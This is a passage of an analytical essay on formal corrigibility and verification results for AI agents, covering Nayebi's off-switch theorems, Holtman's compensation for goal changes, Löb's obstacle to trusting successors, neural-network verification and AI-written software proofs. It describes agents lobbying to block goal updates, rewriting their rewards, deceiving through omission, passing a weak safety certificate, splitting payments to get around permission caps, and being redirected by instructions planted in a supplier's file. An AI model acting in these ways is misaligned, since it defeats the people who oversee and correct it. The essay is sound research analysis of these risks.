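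The core of the single-round theorem is that every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells no lies and incurs no impact penalty, and then does the task as well as it can within those limits. This holds however often the person errs, and even when the agent and the person see different parts of the situation. Nayebi cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that, when they see different parts in the ordinary off-switch game, giving the person more information can make the agent less inclined to wait.

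This design also makes the agent wait when waiting is the worse choice. With weights suited to the earlier example, it would let the person tossing a coin decide, even though that is worth 1 and acting is worth 2. It would also lose points for shutting itself down after discovering that someone had hacked it.

The truthfulness term doesn't prevent misleading omissions, because saying nothing counts as truthful. An invoice agent could leave a suspicious payment out of its daily summary without violating the term. Once the safety terms are satisfied, the agent also chooses whichever permitted message leads the person to the reply with the best expected task score. Nayebi relies on the low-impact term to prevent misleading omissions, which works only if the designers chose impact measures that detect them.

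Nayebi also proves an impossibility theorem for agents that maximise a single stream of rewards. If such an agent can rewrite its future rewards to exceed every genuine one, it will do so, and no reward function makes it corrigible in every environment. The proofs about the five terms avoid this problem by capping the value of each round, which excludes such an action from the model. Using five terms is not enough to avoid it, because their weighted sum is still a single number.

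A deferential agent is not necessarily beneficial, either. In one of Nayebi's examples, the agent's action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the person approves everything. The agent defers perfectly and still causes the worse outcome. The proof of deference doesn't depend on the person's judgement, but to prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume that the person switches the agent off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is not itself harmful on average.

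### Learning errors and repeated decisions

A trained agent would have only an approximation of this utility function, so Nayebi also allows for two errors. The *model error* is the largest gap between the learned function and the true one in any situation. The *control error* is how far the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible. In a single round, the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or incurs an impact penalty is at most

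> (control error + 4 × model error) × (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + 1/m₃)

where m₁, m₂ and m₃ measure how comfortably the weights satisfy the three conditions. For the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, these margins are 1, 3 and 1. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is about 12%. Reducing it to one in a thousand requires errors below about 0.00009.

Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as an average, but the theorem needs a bound that holds in every situation. This is much harder to achieve because training can make the average error tiny while leaving large errors in rare situations, which may be the ones where shutdown matters.

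An agent that makes repeated decisions may also break a rule now to score more later. Nayebi's multi-round theorem uses a *discount factor* γ, so a reward in the next round counts γ times as much as the same reward now. Each margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights plus B·a₅.

This requires γ to be below 0.1. The margin for low impact is at most a₄, and the ranking and the first condition together make M greater than 4.5a₄, so a₄ must exceed 9a₄γ/(1 − γ). Developers commonly train agents with a γ such as 0.99. Nayebi gives a looser limit of one third at best and suggests capping the rewards when γ is higher. But a cap that applies equally in every round also limits what the agent gains by behaving well now, so this method of proof still works only if γ is below one half.

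If both errors are zero, the theorem rules out violations in every round. Otherwise, the bound includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. When γ is 0.1, this factor is 11 for two rounds and more than a billion for ten. The bound grows linearly with the errors but not with the number of rounds, although Nayebi's summary of the work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, describes the failure probability as growing linearly rather than exponentially.

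A commenter on the summary doubted that strictly ranked goals would work for an agent that plans ahead. Nayebi replied that the safety terms are one-step tests, so the best action under them does not depend on predictions about the future. The reply holds for an agent that applies the tests separately in each round, but the agent in the theorem adds up their scores over all rounds, which is why γ has to be so small.

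Two further parts of the multi-round theorem establish very little. One concerns the loss of human control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and assumes that the agent commits no violations. Over ten rounds, it shows only that the chance of this loss passing 0.9 is at most 96%. The other guarantees a net benefit, but only if the agent gets the highest possible task score, B, in every safe situation and the error is zero.

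### Agents that someone has tampered with

These theorems assume that the agent still has its original terms. If an attacker may have rewritten the agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility is undecidable, by a halting-problem argument like the one behind Rice's theorem. Nayebi therefore asks only whether the agent has zero probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps, and argues that a randomised algorithm can answer this in polynomial time.

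The proposed algorithm runs the agent many times, adds random noise to each result to protect private data, and certifies the agent if the average violation rate is below one quarter. If the agent and its environment are deterministic, every run has the same outcome, and averaging removes the noise. But if either involves chance, an agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs will almost always pass, so the certificate doesn't prove that such an agent is safe.

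### Compensating the agent for a change of goal

An earlier design does not require the agent to ask permission before each action. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, lets people upload a new goal through a terminal whenever they like, and compensates the agent for the change. The model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. When the goal changes, the agent's utility function adds a one-off payment:

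> expected future score under the old goal − expected future score under the new goal

The agent therefore expects the same total with or without the update, and gains nothing by preventing it.

In Holtman's example, an agent runs a car factory that makes ten cars per step. It scores 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people decide they prefer electric cars and upload a goal that scores −2 for each petrol car, so the agent's best score falls from 20 points per step to 10. To delay the update, the agent can build nine petrol cars in a step and use the remaining resources for lobbying. If it takes two steps of lobbying to delay the update by one step, the agent loses 4 points by lobbying and gains 10, ignoring discounting. An ordinary agent therefore lobbies. In simulations of 25 steps, the agent with the compensation payment never lobbied, however effective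 lobbying was.

Holtman proves that this agent always acts like one that pursues its current goal and assumes the goal will never change. The proof covers every MDP of this form, as long as the terminal correctly records when the goal changes. A second theorem, that the agent is indifferent to who controls future updates, also requires the terminal to be isolated in a technical sense that Holtman admits is hard to put into plain language.

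Neither theorem requires the agent to be uncertain or the people to be competent. But an indifferent agent may have no reason to look after the terminal and might dismantle it for parts. The factory agent might also scrap its equipment for making electric cars, because it plans as if it will make petrol cars forever. Nayebi's switch-access and low-impact terms address this kind of damage, but they require an approval for every action. Attackers are also a problem. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, an earlier paper by Holtman (2019), proves that a similar safety layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", but notes that hostile ones may contain forces strong enough to break it.

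### Can an agent trust its successor?

Nayebi's multi-round theorem requires every agent that the original creates to inherit the same five terms. An agent that improves its own design needs more freedom. It cannot predict its successor's decisions in detail, so it must approve the successor by reasoning about how the successor makes decisions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff identified a logical obstacle to such approval in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), and Fallenstein and Soares examined the obstacle further in 2015.

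Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in some formal proof system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system, but finds proofs faster. To approve the successor in general, the agent needs to prove this statement in T:

> For every action b, if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

The statement looks harmless, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 makes it a trap:

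> If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

Here φ can be any statement, such as "emptying the company's account is safe". If T proved the general statement about actions, it would also prove that every action is safe, including emptying the account. T would then prove falsehoods, and its safety proofs would be worthless. So if T is reliable and some actions are unsafe, the agent cannot prove what it needs to approve its successor.

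The proof of Löb's theorem starts from the assumption that T proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ" and the arrow means "if … then". A standard construction gives a self-referring sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ.

1. By this equivalence, T proves that if ψ is provable, then □ψ → φ is provable too.
2. T also proves that if ψ is provable, then □ψ is provable, because T can verify its own proofs.
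3. Combining these, T proves □ψ → □φ.
4. Since T proves □φ → φ, it also proves □ψ → φ.
5. That is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and therefore also □ψ.
6. From steps 4 and 5, T proves φ.

An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker proof system. An agent that uses a proof system T plus the assumption that T is reliable can approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor must give its own successor an even weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

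Limiting the length of proofs doesn't solve the problem on its own, although the lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* list it as a possible solution. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which applies once the limit is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that a weaker assumption about the proof system is enough. The theorem is also useful in open-source game theory, where it implies that two copies of a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate find the proofs and cooperate with each other.

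Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and proposes two replacements. But most existing models of rational agents rely on the standard logics, so researchers would have to rebuild those models.

A designer can also restrict what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests allowing it to prove theorems but not to act, or limiting which parts of its code the agent may rewrite. This gives up some of the speed or flexibility that made the successor attractive. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, would instead require every self-modification to come with a proof. The agent can then check each proof without trusting the successor's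 reasoning in general. But somebody has to find a proof for every change, and the agent can't make even a good change until they do.

Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to sketch two theorems about agents that never strictly prefer to modify themselves. Both assume that an agent's success depends on what it does, not how it thinks. One covers agents that choose their entire policy in a single calculation, which Demski and colleagues consider unrealistic for powerful agents.

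The other covers agents that decide one situation at a time, but it has to assume that their separate decisions are well coordinated. In one example, an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. An agent that expects its other choice to be red will choose red, and may receive $5 instead of $10. Demski and colleagues call the assumption that rules out such cases "bold and unjustifiable".

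*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a system that makes rough estimates from arguments rather than proofs could also trust itself. But these estimates lack the certainty of a proof because new arguments can overturn them.

Löb's theorem is less of an obstacle for people than for the agent. People can use a stronger proof system to prove properties of both the agent and its successor. Or they can keep a small part of the system fixed, like the check in the invoice example, and let everything else change.

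### Can a trained model have the right utility function?

The main objection to all these designs is that nobody knows how to give a trained model a chosen utility function. Developers cannot tell from good training scores what a model would pursue in situations that training did not cover. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises a general version of this objection, arguing that if a superintelligent agent accepts constraints because it values them, that is "the alignment problem restated, not resolved".

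Nayebi replies that the theorems reduce the problem to ordinary machine learning, because the proofs show how the agent will behave if developers estimate the five terms accurately. For language models, Nayebi suggests estimating deference from the probability that the model assigns to stopping, truthfulness from tests of factual accuracy, and impact from changes in the model's internal state. The 2025 version of the paper calls the framework "implementable". The version published in February 2026 is more cautious and says the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

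This reply answers only part of the objection. Accurate signals let developers score a model's behaviour, but a model trained on those scores may still pursue something else. The theorem accounts for this through the control error, which compares the agent's behaviour with the best possible behaviour under the *true* utility function. If this error is small, the agent already behaves almost as a perfectly corrigible one would. The theorem therefore assumes much of what developers need to establish, although it specifies how small the error must be.

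Holtman proposes wrapping the safety layer around a learning system, so that the agent has the proved properties from the moment someone switches it on. This works only if the agent has an explicit reward function that people can replace, which a language model acting as an agent lacks. *The Veto Variable* attributes to Paul Christiano the more optimistic view that rewarding deference in training may make it stable. These theorems do not establish that prediction.

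Part of Nayebi's design can work without giving the model any particular goal. Software like the invoice check can hold every action until a person approves it, provided the agent has no other way to act. But no simple check can detect whether a daily summary leaves out something the manager would have wanted to know, so honest reporting still depends on the model.

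## What has been proved about agents that run?

The corrigibility theorems describe agents that nobody has built, apart from small simulations. Researchers have also proved properties of programs that run, and how much they can prove depends on where a program's decisions come from. A computer can directly check decision rules that a programmer wrote, and it can often prove firm limits on the output of a small trained neural network. Language models are far too large for either method, so the big proofs of 2026 concern the ordinary software around them.

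### Agents whose beliefs are entries in a list

Some agents, called BDI agents, keep explicit lists of their beliefs (what they take to be true), desires (their long-term goals) and intentions (the goals they are pursuing now). A programmer writes the agent's plans, such as "if you believe that the fuel line has burst, open the valve to the spare one". A belief here is only an entry that a sensor reading or a message adds or removes, and it can be wrong.

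Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, divide an autonomous system into two parts. The agent makes the high-level decisions, as a human pilot would, while a control system handles motors, valves and other continuous processes. They check the agent separately:

1. List every kind of information that can reach the agent from outside.
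2. Give the agent every combination of that information, including combinations that the real world might never produce. A *model checker*, a program that automatically examines every run, tests the property on all of them.
3. State any assumptions about the world as separate logical formulas, and use them to derive stronger properties.
4. If several agents work together, check each one alone and combine the results by ordinary proof.

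The second step takes a lot of computation, but its result doesn't depend on a model of the agent's surroundings. A detailed model would contain many assumptions, and Dennis and colleagues point out that even the people who built it may not notice them all. Where possible, their checker runs the agent's actual program instead of a simplified description of it. This is usually much slower, but it removes the risk that the description and the program differ.

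Dennis and colleagues check that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. This differs from an ordinary safety property, which requires that nothing bad ever happens.

Suppose a programmer rewrites the invoice agent in this style, with one plan, which is to pay any invoice that the agent believes is approved and does not believe is paid. Managers can send two messages, "approved" and "cancelled", and each adds a belief. The property to check is that the agent never pays an invoice it believes is cancelled. The checker tries the messages in every order and finds a counterexample, in which the approval arrives, then the cancellation, and the agent pays anyway because its plan has no condition about cancellation. The programmer can correct this bad decision by adding one.

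If a manager cancels an invoice but the message gets lost and the corrected agent pays, the theorem still holds because the agent never believed the invoice was cancelled. Its decision was right for the information it had, and the fault lies in the message system. A model that tracks only the money cannot distinguish a fault in the agent's decision from a fault in the message system. This distinction also helps investigators who query a program after a crash.

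Dennis and colleagues describe their safety property in words as the agent never believing that something bad happens. A robot with its camera unplugged would satisfy this description because it would never detect anything bad. Their formula is stricter because it requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. The blind robot fails this test if its program requires evidence before adding the belief. In either version, the guarantee covers the agent's decisions, not their effects. Dennis and colleagues assume that engineers have separately established what the control system does when the agent gives it an order.

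### A robot that tries to keep people out of a hole

Alan Winfield and colleagues built a small robot that predicts the consequences of its actions and uses the predictions to protect people. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rewrote the robot's decision-making part so that a model checker could examine it (*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, 2015).

This part, the *consequence engine*, simulates each action open to the robot and lists what would happen to the people and to the robot. Each outcome has a severity score; in Winfield's description, for example, being safe scores 0, a collision scores 4 and falling into a hole scores 10. The engine keeps the actions with the lowest total for people and, among those, the ones with the lowest total for the robot. The robot then picks the remaining action that brings it closest to its destination. It will therefore bump into a person if that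 stops the person from falling into a hole.

In Winfield's physical experiments, other small robots stood in for people and turned aside when the rescuer robot came near. With one "person" in danger, the rescuer saved it every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

A model checker can't search the endless possibilities of a physical room, so Dennis and colleagues used a grid of five squares by five with a hole in the middle. The robot and two people start along one side. The robot can move to any square in one step, and each person has a 50% chance per step of moving towards the hole. The results were mixed:

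- They proved that the robot always reaches its destination.
- They could not prove that nobody falls into the hole, because in some runs the hole lies between the robot and the person it needs to reach.
- They proved that if the robot believes a person is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that this person has fallen in. This holds for both people.

They then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In the model, the first person never falls into the hole, and the second falls with probability 0.71875 (23/32).

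The theorem about rescues is correct even though there is a 72% chance that somebody falls, because it applies only when there is a safe path. There is no safe path whenever the second person needs help, partly because of the robot's first move. It always goes first to the far corner, the closest it can safely get to its destination, and from there the hole blocks its way. Nobody is close enough to the hole at that point for the engine to detect any danger, so the move breaks no priority. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine evaluates one action at a time and cannot avoid moves that leave it with only bad options later.

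They also checked the engine without a grid. They gave it four abstract actions, and for each one the simulation could predict any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That makes 16 possible predictions per action and 65,536 combinations across the four actions. In every case, if the engine selected an action that would put a person in the hole, all the other actions would have done so too. If it selected one that would put the robot in the hole, every alternative would have put a person or the robot in the hole, or a person in a collision.

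This second theorem is about the program's own choices. It shows that the engine follows the priorities its designers gave it in any environment, provided the simulator's predictions are right. Dennis, Fisher and others had earlier proved a result of similar form for autonomous vehicles. The vehicle never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one, and otherwise picks the least unethical plan.

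All of this depends on someone writing the agent's beliefs, plans and priorities by hand. A trained network has weights instead, and nobody knows how to read a list of beliefs from the weights of a large network.

### Putting a limit on a network's output

Even so, a computer can calculate limits on what a network will do. Take a network with two smoke sensors as inputs, x₁ and x₂, each giving a reading from 0 to 1. Its output is an alarm level:

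> y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂)

Since ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, the network outputs the larger of the two readings, as in Bollig's first example. The specification is that the alarm level never exceeds 1.

The quickest method is *interval arithmetic*, which works out the range of each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output has the same range, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification. The sum could reach 2 only if x₂ were 0 in the first neuron and 1 in the second, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this case out because it treats the neurons separately.

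A more careful method keeps x₂ in the calculation. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing the first neuron with this line gives

> y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5

This is closer but still not enough. The last method splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁. If x₁ < x₂, the first neuron outputs 0 and the output is x₂. Both x₁ and x₂ are at most 1, so the output is at most 1 in either case, which proves the specification.

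All three methods are sound, since none of them gives a limit that the network can exceed. The first two are incomplete because they fail to certify a network that satisfies its specification. Their failure doesn't show whether the network violates its specification or the method is too crude. But a crude method is sometimes enough. If the specification allowed alarm levels up to 1.6, the straight line would certify the network without any splitting. The number of cases can double with every neuron split, so good verification software first calculates limits that need little computation and splits only where they are inconclusive.

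Loose limits do more damage when the network acts repeatedly. Suppose each output becomes the next x₁, while x₂ is a new sensor reading, so that the network remembers the highest reading so far. Starting from readings between 0 and 1, the three methods give these limits on the output:

| Method | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2 | 11 |
| Straight line | 1.5 | About 4 |
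| Splitting into cases | 1 | 1 |

The limit from interval arithmetic grows by 1 at every step. The limit from the straight line, which has to change as the range widens, also keeps growing, but more slowly. Splitting proves that if x₁ starts between 0 and 1, the output is also between 0 and 1. By induction, as in the invoice proof, every later output is too.

### From two neurons to millions of weights

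The best-known proofs about a learned policy concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers compressed an experimental version of its large decision table into 45 networks of 300 ReLU neurons each. Each network receives the distance, direction and heading of another aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

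In the 2017 paper that contains the hardness result for ReLU networks, Katz and colleagues also presented an SMT solver for such networks, which they tested on these collision-avoidance networks. They proved that 42 of them never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within a specified range of distances and speeds. The solver found counterexamples to some other properties and ran out of time on a few.

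The theorem is directly about the network's choices, and it covers every situation in a continuous range, which no amount of testing could do. But it applies to only one piece of advice at a time. It does not prove that two aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how they fly, the sensor readings and the network's later advice.

Verification software has improved much since 2017. In the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, programs check the same networks against the same specifications within a time limit. Eight teams took part in 2025. The program α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. It uses straight-line limits and splitting, much as described above, but it runs on graphics processors and chooses the lines that make the limits as tight as it can. Its developers report that it handles image-recognition networks with millions of weights.

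That number is less impressive than it sounds, because the difficulty of a proof depends on the specification as well as the size of the network. A typical specification for an image network is that the network gives the same answer if each pixel of one particular photograph changes very slightly. Under such small changes, most neurons stay firmly on or off and need no splitting. A theorem about every possible photograph would be much harder to prove, and it would also need a formula for what each photograph shows.

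Both parts of the problem are harder for a language model. The model has billions of weights or more, and small changes to the numbers that represent a word do not correspond to anything a user might type. No one has a formula that separates an honest summary of the company's payments from a misleading one.

### Proofs that use what a network has learned

The methods above treat a network simply as arithmetic. Researchers who understand how the network solves its task may be able to write a much shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of several whole numbers, and wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies to establish a minimum accuracy for each model.

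Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them gives its exact accuracy but no information about larger networks. Gross and colleagues found that these transformers work in two steps. They attend most to the largest number, then copy whatever they attend to into the answer. A proof can therefore calculate the most attention the smaller numbers could receive and check whether that could change the answer. One family of strategies uses this to consider numbers in threes instead of fours, which reduces the work to the order of 64³, or about 262,000 cases.

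The shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. A trained network matches the two-step description only approximately, and a short proof has to allow for all the small deviations pushing in the worst possible direction at once. This almost never happens, but ruling it out case by case makes the proof long again. Gross and colleagues see this accumulation of unexplained errors as a main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger networks.

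Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross (2024) later had partial success on a harder task in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. For 45% of the networks they trained, their explanation led to a proof of at least 95% accuracy, and checking it took a third of the time needed to try every pair.

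These theorems are about the model's own answers, and they are the closest thing to a proof based on a transformer's internal workings. They cover only networks with one main layer, on tasks with a known right answer, and they guarantee only average accuracy. If a transformer provably gets 95% of the 16.8 million inputs right, it may still fail on 840,000 of them, and the theorem doesn't identify which ones. If the agent had access to money, an attacker would look for those inputs.

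### Turning 239 tests into theorems

Two of these researchers, Gross and Agrawal, also co-wrote Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). This time the theorems are about conventional software. The language model Claude wrote the proofs in a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem.

They started from *fuzz tests*, which feed enormous numbers of generated inputs to a piece of software to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on widely used open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how Anthropic turned the tests into theorems. They fit the general form of a theorem about assumptions A, a model M and a property P:

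- **A:** the input is smaller than 64 megabytes.
- **M:** the compiled program runs on a RISC-V processor under Linux, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory.
- **P:** the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

Claude proved this in a few weeks for 239 test programs that exercise 123 libraries. The number of possible inputs to each program has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean. A program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

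No one could read that much, but Rocq's core checks every step and rejects any invented or mistaken proof. As in the invoice example, a small, trusted program checks what an unreliable language model proposes. People still have to trust the checker, the descriptions of the processor and Linux, and the statement of the theorem.

The attempt to prove that programs don't crash also uncovered bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs overrun a block of memory. Some of the theorems therefore apply only to the repaired code and give no assurance to anyone still running the old version. Anthropic has also published the specifications of programs for which it found no proof.

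P is a modest property, since a library that unpacks compressed files could satisfy it and still return the wrong contents every time. In at least one case Claude proved more, showing that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format meets the format's published standard. The theorems are also limited to RISC-V programs, and most servers and phones use other processors, which run different compiled code.

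For the company in the invoice example, such proofs would block one route of attack. An agent that opens a supplier's attachment relies on libraries like these, and a memory error in one can let a malicious file take control of the whole program. But a well-formed file can still contain an instruction to pay a different account. The library would read the file correctly and pass the instruction to the language model, and the theorem would not cover what the model did next.

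### Signal's compiled code

Google DeepMind went further with a single piece of software. Signal is a messaging app, and other apps use its encryption protocol as well. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026), Kohli and Chaudhuri announced proofs about the protocol's main implementation, the library libsignal. The technical account, by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describes three stages:

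1. A person and an AI agent write the security properties in Lean, and people review each one.
2. A team of AI agents looks for proofs that the compiled program has these properties, using a formal description of the processor's instructions.
3. A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's core verifies it against the approved specification. The agents therefore can't succeed by proving something easier.

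The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in a four-week project. People have to trust only the specifications and the description of the processor, which total about 26,000 lines. This is still a lot to review, but it is 250 times shorter than the proof.

The theorems cover authentication, the secrecy of the first key exchange, *forward secrecy* and *post-compromise security*, which go well beyond not crashing. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals a key today cannot read yesterday's messages. Post-compromise security means that the conversation becomes private again some time after an attacker has broken into a phone and left. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these as the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used protocol. Earlier proofs mostly covered only the protocol's design, so a programming mistake could still break the guarantees.

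EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the main analyses consider attackers with ordinary computers and assume that the underlying encryption methods are hard to break. A separate proof covers the secrecy of the first exchange against a future attacker with a quantum computer. That proof is *symbolic*, meaning that it assumes encrypted messages can be read only with the right key, so it ignores attacks on the mathematics of the encryption.

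In any large proof, the specification might be so weak that even faulty code satisfies it. To check for this, the team put two old Signal bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the system proved that the faulty version violated a security theorem. Two bugs are a small sample, but the test shows that the specification can rule out some faulty code. The system found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined, according to the Wired report quoted in Schneier (2026), *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*.

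The verified program is a small command-line tool, linked to libsignal, that sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (VPNLab, 2026) reports that the proof does not cover group chats, the phone apps, use on several devices, key generation, or leaks through timing or power use. Chaudhuri told Wired that there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software.

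None of these theorems is about an AI model's behaviour, although AI agents wrote the proofs. They matter for agents because the software that restrains an agent is also a program of this kind. The invoice proof depends on the assumption that the running program matches the formal model, and a proof about the compiled program replaces much of that assumption with a theorem. The invoice check is also far simpler than Signal's protocol, so the effort required may no longer be the main reason to go without such a proof.

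### The software that runs an agent

Anthropic's Agent SDK is a toolkit for building agents on Claude that handles tasks such as calling tools and passing on their results. Boris Cherny, who leads the company's coding product, had a Claude model write formal descriptions of the toolkit's code in Lean and sometimes in another language, TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections, some of which fixed race conditions like the one that let two copies of the invoice agent overspend. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss this work in *The proof is in the spec*, a post on a verification company's blog. They agree that the bugs are real, but argue that such an exercise doesn't establish that the code is correct.

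Their reason is that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. If one AI writes the model, the specification and the proof from a short prompt, someone still has to check that the model resembles the code and that the specification is right. The Signal team avoided the first problem by reasoning about the compiled program itself and reduced the second by having people review every specification. Cherny's exercise was cheap and very good at finding bugs, but it proved less about the toolkit than the Signal proofs did about libsignal.

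Permission rules are easier to verify, because they are short and somebody has already written them in a precise language. Suppose that two rules decide which payments the invoice agent may make:

- Allow a payment if a manager has approved it and it is at most $1,000.
- Allow a payment if the supplier is on the list of regular suppliers.

The company believes that these rules cap every payment at $1,000. To check, it uses an SMT solver to search for a request that the rules allow and that exceeds $1,000. The solver finds one, a payment of $1,001 to a regular supplier without approval. Each rule looks sensible alone, and a tester who never tried a regular supplier would miss the gap. If the company adds the $1,000 limit to the second rule and runs the solver again, it establishes that no such request exists. This proves that the cap holds for every amount, supplier and combination of approvals.

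Amazon has used this method since at least 2018 to check who can access data in its cloud service. It translates customers' access rules into formulas for an SMT solver. Its newer rule language, Cedar, leaves out features that would make such checks hard. Amazon's AgentCore service for running AI agents uses Cedar rules to decide which tools an agent may call. It applies the rules outside the language model, so a prompt that deceives the model does not change them.

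The theorem is about the rules, and the agent can still do anything they allow. In the example, it could pay $5,000 to one supplier in five payments of $1,000, because the rules apply to each request separately. Preventing this requires a running total, as in the invoice proof, and therefore a theorem about whole runs instead of single requests. Like the invoice proof, the theorem protects the company only if every payment is checked against the rules.

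## What can go wrong when the proof is correct?

Computers can now check proofs millions of lines long, so mistakes in the reasoning are a minor worry. But a correct proof may not prevent harm. The specification may leave out something people care about, the world may differ from the model, or the program that runs may differ from the one in the proof. A group of agents can also cause harm that no proof about a single agent rules out.

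### The specification leaves something out

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. One goal was to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

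A program that discharges everybody costs $500 per patient, so it provably meets this goal. It also lets every patient with sepsis die. The agents therefore had a second goal, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases. A program that treats everybody meets the second goal and costs $4,000 per patient.

No program could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Even if the program treated nobody else, the total cost would be 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. A proof can establish that a program meets either goal, but people have to decide how to weigh money against lives.

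Nobody would forget about survival here, but omissions are easier to miss when an AI system writes the formal statement. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a test of systems that translate mathematics into formal language. One system had to translate the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 5 × 9 = 45). Its Lean version declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and an "if … then" statement with an impossible condition is always true, so the Lean version could be proved even though the original claim is false.

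A solver can catch this kind of error by looking for a case that satisfies the assumptions, but it can't detect a requirement that nobody wrote down. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics.

Omissions also matter more when the agent is good at finding loopholes. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) warn that a measure can track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure. For example, an agent required to keep deaths on a hospital ward low can comply by discharging dying patients.

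### The world differs from the model

Every model leaves out most of the world, which matters when something left out affects the property being proved. An agent's own actions can also make its model wrong. Großmann describes research by Ensign and colleagues on software that decides where to send police. Police record more crime in the places they patrol, and the software then uses those records to send more police to the same places.

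Suppose two areas have equal crime, but one starts with 11 recorded crimes and the other with 10. If the software always sends its only patrol to the area with more recorded crime, the patrol never visits the second area, so only the first area's count rises. Ensign and colleagues showed that this feedback loop can keep sending police back to the same area even if they record crime accurately wherever they go.

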